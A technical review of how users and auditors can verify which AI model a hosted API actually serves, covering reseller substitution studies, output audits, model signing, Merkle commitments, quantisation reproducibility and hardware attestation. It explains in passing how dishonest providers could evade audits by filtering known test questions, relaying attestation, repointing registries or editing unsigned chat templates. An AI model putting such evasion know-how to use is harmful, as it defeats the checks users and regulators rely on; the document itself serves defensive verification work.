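# Layered verification of AI model identity and its resistance to adaptive attacks

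## What it means to verify which AI model gave an answer

Model verification means checking that a hosted AI model is the one its provider claims to run. The provider runs the model on its machines and returns the model's answers. The user sends text over the internet, usually through a programming interface (an API), and receives text and a model name in return. Nothing in that exchange shows which model wrote the text. The verifier is whoever checks the provider's claim, such as the user, an auditor or a regulator. Model identity means the exact weights (the numbers the model learned in training), architecture, numerical precision and serving configuration that the provider claims to run. Substitution means serving anything else under the claimed name. The serving configuration includes settings such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's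 text.

A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes of memory at the common precision of 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. A model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes and needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic for each word. A provider that charges for the large model but serves the small one keeps the savings, and the user may not notice for a long time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a reseller of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini whose answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a free model with 7 billion weights. When the two models were tested side by side on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 42.93 percent and GPT-4o-mini 44.61, so a customer who asked mostly science questions would have seen little difference in accuracy. The gap was wider on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 3.33 percent and GPT-4o-mini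 14.44.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that send only a share of requests, say one in ten, to a cheaper model. If that model costs a tenth as much to run, the provider saves 9 percent of its computing bill, while nine in ten answers still come from the model the user paid for.

### Four claims behind one model name

A provider that puts a model's name on an answer is making up to four claims at once:

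- The file claim: these are the published weights. A file on some disk matches, bit for bit, the file that the developer released.
- The loading claim: this server loaded them.
- The answer claim: this answer came from them.
- The evaluation claim: this is the model that the evaluators tested.

Each of these can hold while another fails. A provider can download the right file, check it and then load a different one. A server can have the right model in memory while a router in front of it sends the user's request somewhere else.

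The evaluation claim is the one that can most easily be false while the others are true, because evaluators test a whole system and not just a file of weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an auditor who tests a model before its release and later wants to know whether the public version is the same. It may not be, even if the weights are identical, because a new system prompt or safety filter can change the behaviour the auditor measured. The auditor cannot rely on the model's name either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the update had made the model unusually agreeable, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was called "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before could not tell from the name whether their results still applied.

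Model names also vary in precision. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's family (all the Qwen models, for instance), its variant (a dated or instruction-tuned release) and its checkpoint (one exact set of weights). Many catalogues don't separate the three clearly. Evidence about the family alone is weak, because the 70-billion-weight model and its 7-billion-weight replacement may well belong to the same family. This ambiguity matters more as the number of hosts grows. In late 2025, Li and colleagues counted 29 providers on AI Ping, a service that measures and routes model traffic, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

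### How a claim turns false, and who gains

The most obvious motive is money. Running costs fall steeply when a model is smaller or quantised, as Bruckner (2026) observes in *One Token Is Enough*, and the risk of detection has so far been low. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35, so the provider can serve more customers from the same hardware. This saves less than switching to a much smaller model, but it is easier to defend because the provider can say it still serves the same model. Whether that is true depends on what it promised. If it advertised 16-bit weights, the 4-bit version is a substitution.

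Other changes involve no cheating. Providers update their software, replace hardware and patch models against newly found misuse. This gives them a better or cheaper service, and they avoid the trouble of announcing the changes, but it harms people who relied on tests of the old version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months (an endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one model). They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download, where a user might expect the most stability. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software, and no provider confirmed any particular change. Two of the companies the researchers contacted replied that they could not share details.

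When an intruder or disloyal employee tampers with a server to make the model say or leak something, the provider may be as deceived as the user. Chauvin and colleagues note that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. A check on the weights alone would have missed all three, because the alteration was in the prompt.

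Finally, users may reach a model through a gateway, a company that resells access to many developers' models through a single address. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognise each model from its answers and then bought answers from ten gateways, nine of which sold GPT-5. The share of "GPT-5" answers that the classifier recognised as GPT-5 ranged from 13 to 97 percent across gateways, compared with 97 percent on OpenAI's own API. When a gateway substitutes a cheaper model, the gateway keeps the saving, and the user may wrongly blame OpenAI. A mismatch does not establish intent, however. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes replacing all traffic from replacing some of it, and lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes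 of either.

### What auditors have measured

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the weights themselves and compare their answers statistically with the endpoint's. The null hypothesis was that the endpoint was faithful, meaning that its answers followed the same probability distribution as those of Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision. They set the test to reject a faithful endpoint at most 1 percent of the time. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance if all had been faithful.

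That result does not mean that eleven endpoints ran a smaller model. Quantisation, a watermark hidden in the text or a bug in the sampling code would also have triggered the test. Some of the gaps were large all the same: Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B stood about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo does. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters a model's answers. (Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses this.)

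Newer audits have found similar results. In July 2026 Bruckner examined 34 cases in which two providers served the same model through OpenRouter, a large gateway. In ten cases, the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5 percent of pairs of *different* models. This threshold is lenient, but in the worst case, a small Llama model's answers from two hosts differed more than those of a typical pair of unrelated models. Bruckner stresses that updated weights or openly permitted quantisation could explain such gaps.

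Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of costly or regionally restricted models. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them with LLMmap, a tool that identifies models from their replies to chosen questions. Eleven endpoints did not match the advertised model. Two that were sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. On test endpoints built by the researchers, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine models and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so its errors alone cannot explain the eleven mismatches.

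A match, however, did not guarantee similar performance. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, yet the model's accuracy on medical examination questions was about 37 percent there, compared with 84 percent on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

None of these samples is random, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate of substitution. Any such rate would also depend on what the auditor accepts as the same model. Honest providers choose different sampling settings, add default system prompts and apply penalties that discourage repetition. When Mei and colleagues left those penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, their test rejected the model developer's own endpoint in 27 percent of simulated audits, compared with 3.5 percent when the penalties were included. A verifier who has not fixed the permitted configurations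 beforehand will cause many such false rejections, in which an honest provider fails a check.

### Why the provider's own label cannot settle the matter

More simply, the provider could attach a precise label to each answer. OpenAI has come closest with `system_fingerprint`, a short string that its older API returns with every response. According to OpenAI's documentation, the string identifies the configuration behind the response. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a fixed reference. They call a name *i* stable over a context *C*, such as a period of time or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration *s* every time anyone uses it there. Formally, r(i; c) = s for every observation *c* in *C*, where *r* maps the name to a configuration.

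Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. They sent the same prompt every time from one account, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. The fingerprint varied for all six names. The undated name "gpt-4.1" returned 223 distinct fingerprints, and the most common came with only 7.2 percent of its responses. The GPT-4o version dated May 2024 varied least, with 37 distinct fingerprints, the most common of which came with 18.8 percent of its responses. The other three dated versions returned between 77 and 163 each.

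The dated names matter most because researchers cite them as frozen versions. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that provider metadata cannot establish what a safety claim refers to. More than two hundred fingerprints for GPT-4.1 in two months do not imply that OpenAI changed the model's weights that many times. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint means, and different groups of machines running identical weights might return different values. The fingerprint does carry some information, since two of the dated GPT-4o versions shared no values with any other name. But a verifier who sees a new value cannot tell whether it comes from a new model or a new server. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer API omits it.

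Even a perfectly stable string would not prove which model gave an answer, because the provider writes it. A dishonest provider can attach the right string to an answer from the wrong model.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

Stronger checks rely on a few ideas from cryptography, which one small example can illustrate. Suppose a model is so small that its weights file splits into four blocks, A, B, C and D.

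A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the input produces an output that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. If a developer publishes the hash of a weights file, anyone with a copy can hash it and check whether the two values match.

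A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data. It should be *binding*, meaning that whoever made it cannot later pass off different data as the original. It may also need to be *hiding*, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash is binding but hides poorly, because anyone who suspects that a provider runs Llama can hash Meta's file and compare the two values. A provider that wants to keep its file secret therefore publishes H(r ‖ file), the hash of a long random string r joined to the file. Without r, nobody can check a guess about the file.

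A Merkle tree commits to many pieces of data at once and lets a verifier check any one of them alone. For the four blocks, the developer first computes the hashes h_A, h_B, h_C and h_D, then joins and hashes them in pairs:

h_AB = H(h_A ‖ h_B)  
h_CD = H(h_C ‖ h_D)  
R = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

The developer publishes only the root, R. A verifier can check block C by recomputing R from the block, h_D and h_AB. Doubling the number of blocks adds one hash to the check. A 140-gigabyte file split into one-megabyte blocks has 140,000 of them, and 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, are enough to check any one.

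A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Only the holder can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The developer can sign R so that users know where it came from, and a provider can sign each answer together with R and the user's request. The provider could still run the right model once on a common question, store the signed reply and hand it out for months. To prevent this, the user sends a nonce, a fresh random value that the provider must include in the signed message, so a stored reply won't contain the new value. A provider can still sign a false statement, such as "this answer came from R" under a text that a 7-billion-weight model wrote.

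Soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes a check. Suppose the provider's copy differs from the published file in one of the four blocks, and the verifier asks for one block at random. The bad copy passes three times in four, but the probability that it passes ten independent draws is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 percent. In general, if a fraction f of the blocks is wrong and the verifier makes k draws, the soundness error is (1 − f)^k. Sampling therefore works badly when the change is small. If one block in 140,000 is wrong, ten draws would find it about once in 14,000 attempts. Passing also shows only that the provider can produce the published blocks, which it may keep on a disk while computing with something else.

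Designers of cryptographic protocols often aim for a soundness error near 2⁻¹²⁸, a probability so low that nobody will ever see the error occur. Zhang and colleagues' identification tool errs far more often, missing 5 percent of substitutions. Any scheme that combines the two kinds of check has to account for both error rates.

### An attacker who knows the scheme

An error rate measured on unsuspecting providers doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who knows the whole verification scheme and designs the cheating around it. The attacker may be the provider itself or an intruder on its servers. The standard advice for this situation dates from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer assumes that the attacker knows everything except the secret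 key. This assumption suits model verification because auditors publish their methods so that others can repeat them, and providers can read those methods too.

Bruckner sorts dishonest providers into three tiers. An oblivious provider swaps the model regardless of what users ask. A filtering provider recognises known test questions and sends those to the genuine model. An emulating provider makes the cheap model imitate the genuine one's answers. Bruckner argues that emulation is pointless, since a model that matches another on arbitrary questions is as good as the other. The argument is persuasive if the questions really are arbitrary, but less so if the attacker knows that they come from a narrow family. Bruckner leaves the experiment with reworded questions to future work. Ristea and Mavroudis say that no set of test questions can catch a provider that has optimised against those questions.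 They propose a public set that anyone can rerun and a private set that the auditor keeps changing. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the method is public and the auditor can replace the secret questions if they leak.

An attacker who faces several checks will look for the weakest one, or for a claim that none of them covers, so it helps to know what each check leaves the verifier to trust. Five kinds of check are available: commitments, output tests, hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and activation sampling. In hardware attestation, a protected part of a processor (a trusted execution environment) signs a statement of the code and data that the machine has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, here the model's weights. In activation sampling, an auditor samples the intermediate numbers that a model computes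 on the way to an answer. None of the five can establish the evaluation claim alone, because the evaluators must also have recorded a commitment to the exact system they tested.

| Check | What it proves | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment and signature on the model file | This file is the one the publisher signed | The publisher's signing key; that the server uses this file at all |
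| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded this code and, if the measurement covers them, these weights | The chip maker's keys and design; that nobody has physically tampered with the machine; that the approved code is sound |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights turned this input into this output | The cryptographic assumptions and the proof software; that the commitment is to the right model |
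| Sampled audit of committed activations | On randomly chosen requests, the provider's internal values agree with a rerun of the claimed model | An auditor with access to the weights; that the provider cannot predict the sample; a sensible tolerance for rounding differences |
| Statistical test on outputs | No proof, but evidence with a measurable error rate that the answers do or do not fit the claimed model | A genuine reference copy; that the provider cannot tell test questions from ordinary ones |

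## Commitments and signatures on model files

The file claim is the easiest of the four to check, since a published hash is enough for a single file. But a released model is usually a folder of files. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), Hugging Face, a large public store of models, recommends dividing weights into files of about 20 gigabytes, so the 140-gigabyte model would need seven. The folder also contains a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and often some code. Model signing gives the whole folder one identity and ties it to a publisher.

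### From a folder to a signed identity

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed for this purpose. The publisher runs a program that hashes every file and lists the results in a manifest, M. Each entry pairs a file's path with its hash:

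M = [(config.json, h₁), (tokenizer.json, h₂), (weights-1, h₃), …, (weights-7, h₉)]

The publisher then signs M as a whole and keeps the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's files unchanged. Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, people could mix and match signed files. For example, last year's tokenizer and this year's weights would both pass verification, even if the publisher had never released them together.

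A publisher can sign with a long-lived key or a company certificate. OpenSSF's tool defaults to Sigstore, a public signing service that frees publishers from having to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this "keyless" signing works. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that account and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public, append-only log built as a Merkle tree. The signer receives an inclusion proof, the short path of hashes from the new entry to the log's root.

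The certificate has expired by the time a user downloads the model. The log entry solves this problem because it includes a time. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026), which applies a similar design to packaged software, states the condition as t_start ≤ t_log ≤ t_end, meaning that the log must have received the signature while the certificate was valid.

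The user's program checks the signature, the certificate and the inclusion proof, then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with M. The user must also state whose signature to expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can make a valid one. For the Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives the signer's address as Granite.Preview@ibm.com. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed the folder of a small Granite model and then deleted its configuration file. Verification failed even though the weights were intact.

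*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model's signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that enforces the later check on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. If the check fails, the program that uses the model does not start. The tool is still in alpha, and it checks only programs that the cluster's operator has labelled. On a hosted service the operator is the provider, so the check protects an honest provider from a tampered download but does not help a user who distrusts the provider.

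### Who signs, and what their signatures mean

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One signed entry is a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. To check whether they match Meta's original, a user would also need a hash from Meta.

NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. CoSAI would also like a signature at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between then and publication.

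Google helped build the signing library, recommends Sigstore as the default method, and tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload, under the uploader's account. This requires no effort from the uploader, but it makes the hub a root of trust, because the signature relies on the hub to identify who was logged in. An attacker who takes over the account can also obtain valid signatures.

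### One hash or a tree of hashes

A single hash of a 140-gigabyte file is easy to publish, but a verifier must read all 140 gigabytes to check it. At a disk speed of 2 gigabytes a second, this takes 70 seconds. If one bit is wrong, the hashes differ but don't show where the error is.

A Merkle tree lets the verifier check a small part of the file without reading the rest. Dividing the file into blocks of 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes) gives 140 × 10⁹ / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million leaves. A tree with 25 levels of hashing holds only 2²⁵ ≈ 33.6 million leaves, so this one needs 26 levels. To check one block, the verifier needs the block, the root and 26 hashes of 32 bytes each, which total 832 bytes. The one-megabyte blocks in the earlier example needed 18 hashes, so making the blocks about 250 times smaller adds only eight. The publisher needs more storage, however, because the leaf hashes alone take up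 about 1.1 gigabytes.

Larger leaves reduce the number of hashes per check but increase the amount of data the verifier must read. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one leaf per layer of the network. A model with 80 equal layers would need only 7 hashes per check, but the verifier would have to read a leaf of 1.75 gigabytes each time. The same file has a different root for each block size, so the manifest must state how the publisher divided and ordered the data.

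Checking a few random blocks will expose a provider that has swapped the whole model but will probably miss a small edit. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) consider a model with 7 billion weights in about 27 million blocks, 100 of which an attacker has changed. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one changed block, the verifier must open about 810,000 blocks, and the accompanying hashes come to about 650 megabytes. A verifier who has the file and worries about small edits would do better to hash all of it.

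### What the manifest must cover

A signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but leave templates and configuration files unsigned. Anyone who can edit those files can change how the model behaves without invalidating the signature. Signing the entire bundle and verifying all of it when the model runs makes such edits detectable.

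| Component | What it does | Claim lost if the manifest omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered units that the weights expect | The weights received the text that the user typed |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions, messages and earlier turns into one input | The model saw the conversation in its published form, with nothing added |
| Quantisation settings and calibration data | Determine how the original weights become smaller ones | The small file is a faithful reduction of the signed weights |
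| Adapters | Add small sets of weights that change a base model's behaviour | The base model alone produced the answer |
| Inference code and its settings | Carry out the arithmetic and choose each word | Two servers with the same weights run the model in the same way |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Behaviour measured in an evaluation carries over to the service |

The file format affects how easily a publisher can leave something out of the hash. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, the chat template sits in the same file as the weights and loads automatically, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains. A hash of the whole file covers the template, but a hash of the weights alone does not.

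System prompts need different treatment because providers change them often. A provider can sign the prompt in a separate record that includes the hash of the model's manifest, then replace that record without signing the model's 140 gigabytes again. In the Grok incidents, checking such a record could have revealed the altered prompts if the people who altered them could not also sign a new record.

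Signed records can also carry claims about a model. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and claims about properties, such as a test score. If an evaluator signs a score together with the manifest's hash, later users can tell exactly which model files the score refers to, which they could not tell from the name "GPT-4o".

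### Why a signed original does not vouch for a quantised copy

Many people who run open models on their own machines download a 4-bit version, often made by someone else, instead of the file that the developer signed. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained model weights. They found that an outsider could not rebuild a published file from any of those 198, bit for bit, using only the recorded inputs.

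In 148 cases the source weights and any calibration data were available. But no repository recorded the quantising program's full build environment (compiler, processor type and settings), and GGUF has no field for it. These details can change the quantised weights. Some processors fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice. When two candidate scales for a block of weights are almost equally good, the rounding difference can change which one the program picks.

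Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four models by one publisher. When they supplied the missing compiler setting and the exact precision of each tensor (a block of weights that the file stores as a unit), seven of the eight matched on an x86 processor. In a separate test, one compiler flag made two types of processor produce identical files, with a 0.06 percent increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error.

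When Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration data from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, and these changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished file. A manifest therefore needs a hash of the exact calibration file, and the publisher must make that file available.

Without such records, a verifier who finds a mismatch cannot tell an honest rebuild from a tampered one. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small edits could pass as ordinary differences between builds of a model with 1.5 billion weights. If the build is exactly reproducible, a single edit changes the hash. Signing the 4-bit file does not rule out tampering, because a dishonest quantiser can sign an altered file.

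### Commitments to closed models

Users cannot hash a closed model's files if they cannot obtain them. The provider can still publish a hiding commitment, C = H(r ‖ R), where R is now the root over the whole package. This lets people with access to the files check that the model has stayed the same. Suppose an auditor receives the files and r in March under a confidentiality agreement, recomputes C and signs a statement that this is the model it tested. If a regulator asks for the files in September, the provider cannot hand over a different model that fits the same C.

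The commitment C can't be compared with a public reference, because none exists. Nobody can tell from C alone whether the provider trained a new model or lightly adapted a free one. A change in C over time doesn't show that the model changed, because the same files produce a new commitment if the provider picks a new r.

For an open model, the provider should publish the bare root, which anyone can recompute from the developer's files. A hiding commitment would prevent this public check, which is the main benefit. If a service combines open weights with a secret system prompt, the provider can publish a bare hash of the weights and a hiding commitment to the prompt.

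### Stolen keys and renamed models

A thief with a publisher's signing key can sign anything, and if the key is long-lived, users' checks keep passing until the publisher discovers the theft and revokes the key. Sharif would limit the damage with three tiers of keys: a root key that lasts for years and is kept in protected hardware, model-signing keys that last for months, and keys for signing answers that last for days or weeks. Sharif concedes that a thief who obtains the root key can forge the entire chain.

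Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave less to steal, but someone who takes over the signer's account can request a new one. Users' programs accept a keyless signature only if it appears in the public log, so the publisher can check the log for signatures it did not make. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) therefore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. The OMS format does not require a log entry for a signature made with an ordinary key or certificate, so a thief could sign with a stolen key without leaving a public trace.

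An attacker can also attack the registry, the service that maps a model's name to its files, without compromising the signing keys. Whoever controls the registry can point an existing name at a new hash. If the new files lack a valid signature from the expected publisher, the user's signature check will reject them. But the attacker could instead point the name at an older release with a known flaw, and the publisher's signature on that release would still pass.

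Sigstore's log would not reveal the switch because, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, it records who signed a file and not which registry distributed it. To make the switch visible, the registry would have to log every pairing of a name with a hash. Users could then check that they had received the same version as everyone else, and auditors could see when the pairing changed. A user who needs one exact version can request it by hash instead of by name.

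These protections fail if the log's operator shows different versions of the log to different people. The publisher might see a clean log while a victim sees one with a forged entry. Public logging prevents such "split-view" attacks only if people compare what they see, although Google says it makes them impossible. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* lists sufficient outside monitoring as an assumption. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) likewise makes its guarantee conditional on someone preserving and exporting the log's roots. Changing an old entry changes the root, so a monitor who kept yesterday's root can demand proof that today's log extends yesterday's. Even then, users may load a forged model before anyone notices the entry.

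### From the signed file to the served answer

Signing a model guarantees neither its performance nor its fairness, as CoSAI notes, and it doesn't guarantee that the signer is honest. Sharif's proposed record of training data, for example, includes fields for whether all the data was licensed and how many documents were flagged in a screen for poisoned data. The signature proves who filled in those fields, but not whether the entries are true. If they turn out to be false, users have evidence against the signer and can stop trusting that signer.

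Sharif's proposal would link five signed records, running from the training data through the weights, quantisation and deployment to each answer. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an internet standard. The first version dates from March 2026 and a second from August. Liu and Tsai object that the draft's quantisation record does not require the calibration data, and that a hash of the quantising program is not enough to build an equivalent one on another platform.

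A competing draft, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), starts from the problem that a served response "carries no verifiable statement of what produced it". Signatures on files do not solve this problem, because the provider can still load a different model. Signing each answer does not help either while the provider controls the signing key. Sharif's deployment record has a field for a statement from the server's hardware, which could tie the signing key and the model's hash to a running machine.

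## Hardware attestation of the running server

The hardware statement in Sharif's deployment record would come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates the code it runs from the machine's owner. In data centres this is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host never holds. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the program that shares one physical machine among several virtual ones) can read and change everything inside the virtual machines. Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor. The provider can still switch the machine off, but its software should not be able to read the memory or alter it unnoticed.

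Isolation alone proves nothing to a remote user, so the processor signs an attestation report on what it has loaded. This report is evidence for the loading claim.

### What the processor measures

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the process on AMD's servers. A small security processor on the same chip loads the virtual machine into memory one page (a fixed-size piece) at a time. After each page it computes a new digest from the previous one:

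M_i = H(M_{i−1} ‖ H(page_i) ‖ address_i ‖ type_i ‖ permissions_i)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384, and the last digest, M, is the launch measurement. Changing a single byte, a page's address or the loading order would produce a different M.

In a typical setup, M covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the files it needs to start, the kernel's command line (settings it receives at start-up) and the processor's initial state. It does not cover disks that the system opens later or code that it downloads. The server normally loads model weights from such a disk, so a basic report can prove that the server started the approved software, but not which model that software then read.

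### What the client checks

The report is about a kilobyte long. Besides M, it contains the chip's identifier, the firmware versions, some security settings and a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in to tie the report to one conversation. Suppose the user's program sends a nonce n. The virtual machine creates a key pair for the encrypted connection, with public key K, and puts D = H(n ‖ K) in the field. The security processor then signs the whole report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip.

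The user's program first checks that the report's signature traces back to AMD's root key, which certifies a key for each processor family, which in turn certifies one for each chip and firmware version. The program needs its own trusted copy of the root certificate, since an attacker on the network could supply a false one, and it should check AMD's list of revoked certificates. It then compares M with the expected value, rejects firmware with known flaws and confirms that debug mode is off, since that mode would let the host read the memory. Finally, it recomputes D. The nonce shows that the report is fresh, and K shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the machine that the report describes.

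Relay attacks weaken that last inference. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying the client to a different machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) replies that if the report covers the server's certificate as well as a nonce, a relay needs a private key stolen from inside the TEE, and that stealing the key takes physical access. The danger to model identity is a relay to a machine that someone has tampered with, since another intact machine with the same M would run the same model.

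A matching M identifies the software but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. As Asad and colleagues point out, a virtual machine with a backdoor still gets a valid report. The expected value should therefore come from someone who has read the source code and built the image from it.

Large models also do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts the link to the CPU, and they sign a separate report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU derives its signing key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, and that the verifier compares each measurement in the report with a list of allowed values. The report identifies the GPU's firmware and driver but not the model, so evidence about the model has to come from the virtual machine.

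### Modelwrap: from the boot report to the weights

Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in TEEs, built Modelwrap so that the launch measurement would cover the weights. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) uses a 140-gigabyte model as its example. Modelwrap downloads one exact version from Hugging Face, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. It then divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Each node covers 128 hashes instead of two, so the tree needs only four levels for the 140 gigabytes, compared with 26 in the binary tree described earlier. The hashes add about 0.8 percent to the image's size.

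The root, R, goes on the kernel's command line, which M covers. The machine has read none of the weights at that point, but the measured system includes dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks disk blocks as programs read them. When the serving program requests a block, dm-verity hashes it, follows the tree up to R and returns the block only if the result matches. Otherwise, the program gets a read error. The serving program needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system software in the same way since 2013.

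A provider might swap the disk image for a 4-bit copy of the model. If the provider leaves the root hash R on the command line, the altered blocks fail the check and the model doesn't load. If the provider replaces R with the copy's root hash, the model loads, but the measurement M changes and the user's program rejects the report. Checking a signature before loading would be weaker, because a hostile hypervisor could change the disk after the check. With dm-verity, the kernel checks the same bytes that the serving program receives.

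As with the commitments described earlier, anyone can recompute the root of a public model, but users of a private model can see only whether the root changes.

The dm-verity guarantee covers only the read from disk. Once the weights are in GPU memory, their protection depends on the TEE and the GPU's confidential mode. The approved software must also have no way of answering except by running those weights unaltered. A serving program could read the right weights and then reduce their precision, or forward some requests to a different server. If the approved code already allowed this, the measurement would not change, so code reviewers have to check for it.

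In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, building the image takes 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554-gigabyte one. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80 percent longer with the checks on, so a 70-second load would take about 126 seconds, but this delay occurs only at start-up.

### Releasing weights only to approved hardware

While Modelwrap lets a user check a host, the Weight Custody Manifest, released by the confidential-computing company OPAQUE in September 2026, lets a model's developer check a customer's server before the weights can run there. The developer ships the weights encrypted, with a signed policy that lists the approved measurements. In the exchange described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the server first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. It then returns evidence from its processor,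 and from its GPU if the policy requires it, that binds the challenge to the measurement and to a new public key. If everything matches the policy, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this server can open it, which makes the key useless to someone who relays another machine's evidence.

Permission also expires. A server that fails to renew it on time must stop serving and erase the key.

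The public demonstration shows much less than this. Broker and server run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder for the model's key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE reports that the demonstration released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. All 91 checks in the public test suite passed, but they use invented certificate roots and skip the GPU's cryptography, so they test the decision rules and provide little evidence about real chips. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

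The manifest controls where the genuine weights can run, but a provider with a valid key could still send part of its traffic to a cheaper model on another machine. A user who fears substitution therefore needs a report from the machine that generates the response.

### The price of confidential inference

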